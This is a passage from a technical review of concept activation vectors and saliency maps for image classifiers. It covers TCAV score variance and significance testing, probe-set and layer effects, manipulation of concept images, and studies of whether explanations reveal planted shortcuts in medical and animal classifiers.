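$$\text{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),\qquad \tau(x)^2=z^\top\,\text{Cov}(v)\,z$$

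where $z$ is the gradient of the logit at the chosen layer and $\text{Cov}(v)$ is the covariance of the CAV. They recommend two settings for $\kappa$:

- $\kappa = 1$ turns each vote into the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior knowledge about it.
- $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected score as averaging $s$ runs that share the examples between them, with no more variance. For a borderline input, the variance is about a third lower.

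The table below compares the methods on two photographs, using 125 comparison images in total and the same assumptions as before. Each cell gives the average vote and its standard deviation.

| Method | True sensitivity 0 | True sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard run with all 125 images | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.94 ± 0.23 |
| Average of five runs with 25 images each | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.76 ± 0.19 |
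| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.87 ± 0.17 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1/2$ (matches five runs) | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |

Splitting the images makes the vote steadier, but each of the five CAVs is noisier than one trained on all 125 images, so the vote for the photograph with a sensitivity of 0.2 moves towards 0.5. This is Schnoor and colleagues' main objection to multi-run averaging when examples are limited. They recommend computing a single CAV from all the examples and smoothing the votes.

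But α-TCAV doesn't remove the problem of borderline inputs. Adding comparison images reduces $S(x)$ and $\tau(x)$ together, so their ratio varies as much as before. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote of an exactly neutral input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many images the user adds.

### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept the main part of a ResNet-18 fixed, trained a new non-linear classifier on top of it, and measured the influence of ten attributes on ten bird classes. For each combination, they computed 250 sets of scores with 40, 160 and 400 examples, and repeated everything with three differently trained classifiers. Multi-run TCAV divided the examples among five runs.

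Standard TCAV scores varied most. The setting that matches multi-run averaging had the lowest variance and gave nearly the same average scores as the five runs. Both smooth versions ranked the concepts almost exactly as the methods they were derived from, so someone who only wants to rank clearly different concepts has little reason to switch to them.

They checked the votes for single photographs by computing a reference CAV from a larger set of images and measuring how well each vote predicted the sign of the sensitivity along it. Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. With a reference CAV computed from all the images together, $\kappa = 1$ did best. Some species have an attribute more often than others, so this CAV may partly reflect differences between species. When the reference CAV gave each species equal weight,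 the more cautious setting that matches five runs was generally better.

The variance of the class scores fell with more examples for every method, including standard TCAV, which is further evidence that the levelling off isn't universal. The test doesn't show that any of the scores measure the attribute's true influence, because the reference is itself a CAV.

### How to use a limited number of examples

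Both papers find that the CAV's variance falls as $1/N$ and that sensitivities near zero make the standard score unstable. They disagree about whether to divide the examples among several runs, partly because Wenkmann and Garreau want a score that repeats, while Schnoor and colleagues also consider how far the expected score is from the one a perfectly estimated CAV would give.

They also split the images differently. Wenkmann and Garreau use all the concept images in every run and divide only the comparison images. Schnoor and colleagues divide both, which makes each run's CAV even noisier.

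Random comparison images are usually easy to get, so a user can run TCAV 30 times with several hundred new ones each time. The large sets make each CAV precise, and averaging over the runs reduces the effect of borderline inputs. This takes little compute if each CAV is calculated as a difference of averages.

Concept images are usually scarcer than random comparison images. Broden, a common source of concept images, has about 50 per concept on average. If concept images are as varied as random ones, using 50 of each gives the CAV a variance proportional to 1/50 + 1/50. Using 5,000 random images instead of 50 only cuts that variance by about half. Standard multi-run averaging can't reveal the remaining half, because every run uses the same concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that more concept images made the CAV steadier in all four kinds of data. A user with few concept images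 should therefore try to collect more before adding runs.

α-TCAV is most useful when both kinds of images are scarce, as in medicine, but it needs more assumptions than averaging does. One is that each input's sensitivity varies normally from one random sample to another. This is reasonable for a difference of averages over many images, but less certain for a few dozen with some extreme activations. The other is that the user knows the CAV's covariance. In practice it has to be estimated, and Schnoor and colleagues note that their guarantee of equal averages and lower variance may then not hold exactly.

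For a difference of averages, the estimate is easier than it looks. The user doesn't need the full covariance of thousands of units, only its effect along one gradient:

$$\tau(x)^2=\frac{\text{Var}_c(z\cdot a)}{n_c}+\frac{\text{Var}_r(z\cdot a)}{n_r}$$

Here $a$ is the activation of an example, and the two variances are those of $z\cdot a$ among the $n_c$ concept images and the $n_r$ comparison images. Fifty images are enough to estimate each standard deviation to within about 10 per cent if the products are roughly normal. The covariance for an SVM has no such simple formula, so it would have to be estimated from repeated runs, which removes much of the saving.

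### What to report with a score

A TCAV result should include the number of runs, the average score and the standard deviation across runs. The standard error of the average isn't enough. In the necktie example it would be only 0.09, so the average of 0.53 would look like a fairly precise neutral result, although no run gave a neutral score. If the runs cluster at two values, it is better to show the score from every run.

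The report should also state the number of concept and comparison images per run, the layer, and the method for finding the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the classifier's regularisation (a penalty on large weights) all affected the variance. A sample size that works for one model may therefore be too small for another. Repeating the analysis with random subsets of the concept images shows how much the score depends on which images are used.

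The reader also needs to know what scores random concepts get. Like Li's chapter, *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs. It uses 30 CAVs per concept, requires a p-value below 0.01, and treats the random CAVs' average score as the neutral value.

However, a test of averages can find a difference even when single random CAVs often get scores as extreme as the concept's. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) showed how serious this can be by testing concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as textures on great white sharks and colours on aprons. TCAV with its usual t-test found a significant effect every time. The network may use some of these concepts, but a test that always finds an effect can't help us choose between them.

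Their alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept and comparison images, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, and repeats this, for example 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's. Suppose a concept scores 0.7 in every run, while the scores of shuffled CAVs are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. A t-test would find the concept highly significant, but half of the shuffled CAVs have scores at least as far from 0.5.

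For the shark textures, the permutation test reduced TCAV's rate of apparent false positives from 100 to 60 per cent. Pfau and colleagues reduced it to 13 per cent by also replacing the gradient with a finite step along the CAV, and to zero after correcting for the number of tests. The percentages are probably based on only about 15 tests, but the improvement is large.

A complete result for the zebra example could then read: "'Striped' had an average score of 0.81 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Each run used the same 60 concept images and a new set of 300 comparison images. Of 500 CAVs trained on shuffled labels, 95 per cent scored between 0.24 and 0.77."

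## Finding out what a concept vector encodes

Users name a CAV after the concept that their images are meant to show. If most of the photographs for "striped" show animals, the vector may also encode fur, and its name can be wrong even if its TCAV score is the same in every run. *Explaining Explainability* examines three causes of such errors: a vector can mix several concepts, encode something different in each layer, or depend on where the concept appears in the image.

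To study these causes in images where the correct answers are known, the researchers made Elements, an artificial dataset. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and also in size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and one image can belong to several. Since every combination of two or three concepts has its own class, a network must recognise each concept separately to be accurate. The small convolutional network they trained was right 99.98 per cent of the time on new images.

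### Concepts that occur together

The cosine similarity of two CAVs shows how much they overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. The researchers trained networks on three versions of Elements and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle":

| Rule for the images | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Every combination is equally likely | no positive association |
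| Only triangles can be red | small but positive |
| Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

The overlap affected the TCAV scores. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the second version "red" did too, although colour has nothing to do with the class.

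The researchers call this score misleading because the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network can classify them correctly without red, but it may still use red when it is present. In the second version, every red object is a triangle, so red is good evidence for the class. Recolouring a blue striped triangle and comparing the logits would show whether the network uses red.

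However, the vector for "red" certainly encodes shape as well as colour. The concept images follow the same rules as the training images, so in the second version every example of "red" shows only red triangles, while the random comparison images contain all shapes. Comparing red triangles with blue and green ones would remove shape from the vector. This is impossible in the third version because it has no triangles in other colours, and nothing in training requires the network to distinguish "red" from "triangle".

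Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, had negative similarities. The researchers conclude that the vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green", and that the network has built in this reasoning. But the comparison images alone can produce negative similarities. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of three colours. Its average activations are (1, 0, 0) for images with only red objects and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for random images, so the vector for red is the difference, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The vector for blue has a cosine of −0.5 with it, even though each colour has its own unit. With six colours the cosine is −0.2, which fits the weaker negative similarities the researchers found in a six-colour version.

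On natural photographs, a table of similarities can reveal unsuitable concept images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the concepts closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" was close because many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road. This check only covers concepts for which the user has a CAV, so it would miss the fur in the striped photographs unless the user also had a CAV for fur.

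### Different vectors in different layers

Let $f$ be the part of the network that computes a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's activations $a$. *Explaining Explainability* calls a vector $u$ in the earlier layer and a vector $v$ in the later one consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a+u)=f(a)+v$$

A step along either vector would then have the same effect on the rest of the network.

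A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. With $u = 1$, raising the input from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v$ fits both cases.

For smooth functions, differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives

$$f'(a+u)=f'(a)$$

so the slope of $f$ has to repeat with every step of $u$. Only a linear function has this property, or a linear function plus one that repeats itself with period $u$. A network is unlikely to have that form, let alone with a period that matches a CAV.

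The definition is stricter than TCAV requires, because TCAV uses only the rate of change for very small steps. By the chain rule, the sensitivity to $u$ in the earlier layer equals the sensitivity to $f'(a)\,u$ in the later one. But $f'(a)$ differs between images, so each image has its own matching vector, whereas TCAV uses one vector for all images.

In the ResNet-50, the "striped" CAVs of different layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but worse than vectors optimised to match, which still did not match perfectly. The layers probably encode different aspects of a concept. When the researchers generated images that push the activations along the "car" CAV, earlier layers produced box-like shapes and later layers recognisable parts of cars.

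Scores from two layers can therefore contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at a neighbouring layer, although the classifiers detected shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at both. To measure how common this is, the researchers took the share $p$ of layers in which a concept scored above the average for random CAVs, and computed

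$$|2(p-0.5)|$$

This measure is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes on ImageNet. With eight layers and random directions it would be about 0.27, so layers usually agree. But 23 per cent of the combinations in Elements and 14 per cent on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A user who tests only one layer can't tell whether other layers would disagree with it.

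### Where the concept is in the image

A CAV learned from a convolutional layer has a separate part for each position in the image. If the striped objects in the concept images are always on the left, the CAV can encode "striped on the left". One can check for this by computing the length of each part, which *Explaining Explainability* calls its spatial norm. For two positions with two channels each, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right has norms of 1 and 0, so only the left side of the image affects the score.

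When the concept could appear anywhere in the images, the norms averaged over many CAVs were even across positions, although each single CAV had its own pattern that depended on the random comparison images. Averaging over runs therefore removes accidental patterns but keeps any pattern that all the concept images share.

Testing for position on purpose can also be useful. The researchers trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. "Striped left" scored high, while "striped right" often did no better than random CAVs, so the test correctly showed that the network's response depends on position. The scores for the two sides also differed in a vision transformer, where spatial norms don't work, but by much less than in a ResNet-50.

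### The choice of images

All these problems depend on the probe set, and two reasonable probe sets can give very different vectors. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a scene-recognition ResNet-18 by computing CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92 per cent for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal. (The AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.) Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

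Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the collections have different content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. Random variation, which affects any CAV in a layer with many units, may also account for part of the difference. Training a CAV on each half of one collection and comparing the two would show how much. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data. They also recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, since they found that many were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain.

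The comparison images matter as much as the concept images. Suppose that a layer of a skin-cancer classifier has two units. Lesions with regular streaks have average activations of (3, 1), those with irregular streaks (3, −1) and those without streaks (0, 0). The difference of averages then gives these vectors, before scaling them to length 1:

| Comparison images | "Regular" | "Irregular" | Cosine |
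|---|---|---|---|
| No streaks | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| A third of each kind | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| The other kind of streaks | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

If the gradient of the melanoma logit is (1, −2), the sensitivity to "regular" is positive with the first comparison and negative with the other two. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The first compares regular streaks with no streaks, and the last compares regular streaks with irregular ones.

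### The melanoma classifier

*Explaining Explainability* applies its checks to a case modelled on a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, who used CAVs from a single layer in skin-cancer diagnosis. The original data are not public, so the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma using ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs. The model reached an AUC of 0.91.

The concepts came from another collection, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical signs. Streaks, for example, were labelled as regular, irregular or absent. The researchers added three concepts unrelated to the disease that might mislead the network: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 CAVs for each.

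The first classifiers, trained to distinguish the clinical signs from random images, were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, when guessing would give 50. Using images labelled "absent" for the comparison instead raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. Classifiers for the three misleading concepts reached 80 to 90 per cent, probably because those concepts are visually simpler.

The TCAV scores looked convincing with both kinds of comparison images. For many clinical signs, they agreed across layers, and the irregular forms scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Someone who saw only these scores might have concluded that the network identifies melanoma the way a doctor does.

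The similarities between the CAVs were evidence against this. Regular and irregular forms of a sign are opposites in diagnosis, so their vectors should be less similar to each other than to those of other signs. With "absent" images for comparison, they were often the most similar pair. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular blood vessels, and zero or less with every other concept's vector. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images. The researchers suspect that the two vectors were similar because they shared comparison images, as in the first row of the table above.

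They therefore reject both sets of clinical CAVs, one because it barely detects the concepts and the other because it doesn't represent them. They are clearly right to reject the first set. Rejecting the second is somewhat harsh, since 0.11 is a small overlap and a vector for "irregular vessels rather than none" has a meaning, even if it isn't what the label suggests. Training the vectors to separate regular from irregular examples would have tested more directly what doctors look for.

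The spatial norms were more reassuring. They were highest in the centre, where the lesion is, for the clinical signs, and in the corners for dark corners, at least in earlier layers. For dark borders, only the top of the image stood out. The researchers randomly flipped the images for all three misleading concepts and retrained the CAVs. This improved the classifiers' accuracy and gave significant scores in more layers, but the norms for dark borders remained lopsided.

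Even with these better vectors, the scores gave only weak evidence that dark corners affect the network. The ruler seemed to raise the melanoma logit at one layer and lower it at another. The classifiers at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, so there was no good reason to trust either layer more.

Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a similar concept collection in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*. They trained 48 skin-lesion models on three datasets with different imaging equipment. They then combined the TCAV scores into one number that is high when signs of melanoma count towards a melanoma diagnosis and harmless signs count against it. This number changed little when they tested a model on photographs from a dataset it wasn't trained on. But they always took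 the concept images from the same collection, so the study doesn't show whether the scores would also be stable with a different probe set.

### Manipulated examples

Since a few dozen concept images determine the CAV, someone who can alter them can alter the explanation without touching the model. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed the pixel values in photographs of striped textures by at most 8 out of 255. They measured the average concept sensitivity for zebras rather than the share of sensitivities that were positive. In four layers of an InceptionV1 network, this average fell from a range of 0.66 to 0.90 to a range of 0.17 to 0.44. The altered images also lowered it in layers and network designs they weren't made for. Random noise lowered it from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer, so the method is fragile even without an attacker.

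An attack can also make an irrelevant concept look important. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used Brown and Kvinge's method on the concept "dotted" for zebras in GoogLeNet. The TCAV score rose from 0.52 to 0.96 at the attacked layer, and from 0.46 to 0.75 on average over all layers.

The choice of comparison images is another weak point. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that this choice is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the vector. They illustrate this with an attack that pushes TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. The attack is a worst case because it works directly on the activations, and an attacker limited to real photographs might achieve less. An auditor can guard against both kinds of attack by collecting concept and comparison images independently of the model's developer and checking that a second set gives a similar vector.

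### One vector for all layers

He and colleagues also propose a way to reconcile CAVs that disagree between layers. Their method, GCAV (global concept activation vector), first compresses the CAVs from all layers to the same number of dimensions. It then trains a small network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together and separate them from random CAVs. Finally, it merges the CAVs for the concept into one vector and converts this back into a vector for each layer, which the user can test as usual.

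The scores vary much less across layers. For zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019 for "dotted" and from 0.185 to 0.042 for "striped", while the average score for "striped" changed only from 0.78 to 0.70. Under the attack described above, the score for "dotted" rose from 0.38 to 0.49 at the attacked layer and from 0.37 to 0.53 on average. The rise was smaller than with ordinary CAVs, but it still moved the average from below the neutral value to above it.

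However, GCAV's training penalises differences between the layers' scores, so small differences are not evidence that the vector is right. If stripes affect the output differently at two layers, GCAV obscures the difference. Where ordinary scores disagree, the merged score may be a compromise that is accurate for neither layer. The method needs CAVs from many layers, and several extra networks to process them. It also doesn't correct for unsuitable concept images, because every layer's CAV comes from the same images.

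### Separating related concepts

Another approach is to train the vectors for several concepts together and penalise any overlap. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\|CC^\top-I\|^2$$

where the first term measures how well each vector fits its own concept, the rows of $C$ are the CAVs, and $CC^\top$ contains their cosine similarities. The second term is zero when all the vectors are at right angles. The method needs images labelled for every concept, a layer with many more units than there are concepts, and a sensible $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too large, the vectors end up at right angles but no longer represent anything.

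They tested it on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes and on artificial birds whose beak type predicted the tail type 70 per cent of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost exactly at right angles and still detected their concepts nearly as well as before. Separating the vectors helps when editing images. Adding "necktie" to a face with an ordinary CAV can also add a moustache, because the two often occur together in the photographs, but the separated vector adds only the necktie.

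Keeping concept vectors at right angles is harder to justify when the goal is to explain a model. If a network represents beards and moustaches partly with the same units, their true directions overlap, and forcing them apart gives two vectors that the network doesn't use. A vector can detect a concept well even if the network doesn't use it, as Pahde and colleagues' comparison of the SVM with PatternCAV showed. Erogullari and colleagues let the user adjust the penalty for chosen pairs of concepts, but the user then has to know which overlaps are real.

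*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that concepts be at right angles to each other. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the others and the correct answer. The method first finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It removes this pair, looks for the next one, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1 per cent. Within each pair, the concept with the largest weight gets credit for everything it can explain, and each weaker one gets credit only for what is left.

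Suppose an activation depends only on a patient's sex, and sex correlates with income at 0.6 in the data. Analysed alone, income explains 0.6² = 36 per cent of the activation's variance, so it looks important. In the joint analysis, sex comes first and explains all the variance, leaving none for income to explain.

In simulations with 30 concepts and 500 images, Rane and colleagues compared each method's results with the known importance of each concept, scoring error from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the logit, a standard regression measure did marginally better than ICON. ICON is a clear improvement at the internal layers, but it still assigns a good part of the importance to the wrong concepts.

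They also tested skin-cancer classifiers with an artificial trace of a microscope lens in some images. For a network trained without the trace, ICON assigned it less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers, even when the trace nearly always accompanied melanoma in the test images. A linear classifier for the trace assigned it up to 12 per cent. When the network had learned to rely on the trace, ICON assigned it up to 43 per cent of the importance for the logit.

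ICON identified sex as the main concept behind one model's predictions of binge drinking from brain scans, which were 60 per cent accurate. A new model trained on data in which sex was uncorrelated with drinking was only 53 per cent accurate, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

ICON needs a few hundred images labelled for all the concepts, which is more than TCAV needs but realistic in medicine. It also measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions the concepts leave unexplained, which was about 22 per cent in a model that estimates age from brain scans. The unexplained variation could come from an unlisted concept or from a listed one that the network encodes non-linearly, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

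Assigning shared variation to the strongest concept is a convention, and it can hide a real influence. If the activation in the example were twice the value for sex plus the value for income, both on a standard scale, sex would be assigned 91 per cent of the variation and income 9 per cent. Shared variation can also be assigned to the correct answer, so a misleading feature that almost always accompanies the disease in the test data may be assigned little. The test data should therefore include enough images in which only the feature or only the disease is present.

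ICON describes which concepts vary with the activations, whether or not the output depends on them. Unlike TCAV, it doesn't measure how the output responds to a change. To address this, Rane and colleagues follow each concept from layer to layer up to the logit. They also recommend confirming any suspicion with a separate test, such as one on new data in which the concept is distributed differently.

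## Using the explanations to find faults in a model

Rane and colleagues knew which of their skin-cancer networks relied on the microscope lens because they had built in that reliance. Researchers have tested saliency maps and TCAV in the same way, by giving a network a known fault and checking whether the explanations reveal it. A further test is whether people who see the explanations find the fault.

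### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 explanation methods they tried highlighted the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the explanation and a mask of the background alone was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, and below 0.1 for the other two, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the values.

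The maps didn't reveal wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from two networks, one that had learned the wrong label and one that had learned the right label. The maps were similar, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 depending on the method. Both maps may be correct, since a network can use the same pixels to memorise a wrong label as to learn a right one.

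The third fault was randomised weights, which guided backpropagation and the positive relevance rules again failed to reveal. The fourth was using a network on images it wasn't trained for. For images of clothes, the gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothes, although the rank correlation of the pixels was almost zero. Someone comparing these maps by eye could easily miss the fault.

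Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. For a network that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with the raw gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Most testers noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The testers rejected the networks with the other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A shortcut is harder to notice because the predictions are often right.

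### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The testers could at least see the backgrounds in every photograph. A shortcut may be missing from the images that a user happens to inspect. Suppose a network estimates age from X-rays of hands, and its logit for "before puberty" is

$$f = b + 5\,\text{ReLU}(t-0.5)$$

where $b$ is the evidence from the bones and $t$ is 1 if the X-ray has a hospital's tag in the corner and 0 if it doesn't. With $b = 1$, the explanations are:

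| | Without the tag | With the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 3.5 |
| Gradient (bones, tag) | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2.5) |

The maps of untagged X-rays correctly show no effect of the tag, however many of them the user looks at.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had put in other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class with the planted shortcut, and clean if fewer than 10 per cent did. The table gives the SSIM for the tag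 on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map of a tagged image, and the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag on tagged images, though the user has to know to look at those images. But the second row is not much lower, so a bright tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. On the dog photographs, the clean network's gradient maps even matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's (0.76 against 0.71). These matches may not all be false alarms, because a clean network's logit can respond to the tag without changing the predicted class.

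In the last row, the gradient-based maps from the two networks differ considerably, except with guided backpropagation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) examines this kind of comparison and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. But a user who has only the faulty network can't make the comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show what the shortcut is.

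TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When the user tested only medical concepts, the scores for the faulty and clean networks were too similar to reveal the fault. Both kinds of explanation had trouble with the blurred background, even when the user knew about it. A map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the network uses the blur or the scenery.

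Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median recommendations for a dog classifier, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
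| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people more doubtful about the faulty model, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. TCAV had an advantage because it names the shortcut and gives it a score, while people using a saliency map have to recognise the shortcut themselves. This is hard even with only two candidates. In Kim and colleagues' study, people using maps identified the more important of two concepts only 52 per cent of the time.

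### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Testing whether people can do this is stricter than asking whether they find a map convincing, which is what Bhusal and colleagues asked their students.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people on three tasks. Each person studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, its maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. One control group got maps made without using the model. The score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without any maps:

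| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM clearly helped people discover this shortcut, raising their average accuracy from about 62 to 82 per cent. Three methods gave a smaller but significant benefit for leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. None of the methods helped people predict when an ImageNet model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

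Scores on deletion tests didn't predict which maps helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps don't help with the foxes because they show which regions the model uses but not what it detects there. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, many other differences between the foxes and the other images would fit the results equally well.

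In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made artificial explanations whose correctness they could control, because real methods differ in more than faithfulness. Their 200 participants saw time series with a highlighted stretch that overlapped the stretch that determined a simulated classifier's answer by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice trials with feedback, the participants predicted the classifier's answers in 20 more.

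People predicted less accurately when the explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, but they did no worse at 55 than at 70, and the comparison of 85 with 100 was inconclusive. A small improvement in a map's correctness may therefore make no difference to its users. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well, and some whose predictions were accurate described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. People's own ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

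Experts may benefit more from saliency maps, but the evidence is weak. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts working with a model that gave concept-based explanations were right 75 per cent of the time without saliency maps and 81.7 per cent with them. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference (p = 0.09).

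### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Medical studies often test a saliency map by checking whether it highlights what a doctor would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) found that saliency maps located diseases less accurately than radiologists did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied the same kind of benchmark to two newer classifiers, counting a hit when the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline. Over 520 findings, the hit rate was 0.575 for a DenseNet and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for other radiologists marking one point. The DenseNet's rate ranged from 0.964 for enlarged hearts at one site to 0.053 for thickened lung linings at another.

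A low hit rate may come from a fault in the network rather than in the map. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map highlights the tube. That map counts as a miss if the tube lies outside the radiologist's outline, and as a hit if the tube lies inside, even though the network hasn't recognised the disease. A map copied from the outline could even score perfectly without using the network.

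Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. On one measure, the maps agreed with a radiologist's gaze about as well as radiologists agreed with each other. This agreement is little evidence of what the network uses. In one malignant case from Poolpol and colleagues' breast scans, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, but the methods' scores on the deletion test differed widely over the whole test set.

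A map might still be useful if it looked wrong whenever the diagnosis was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by training on X-rays from one American hospital and testing there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the diseases that the networks reported were false alarms. For each map they computed

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

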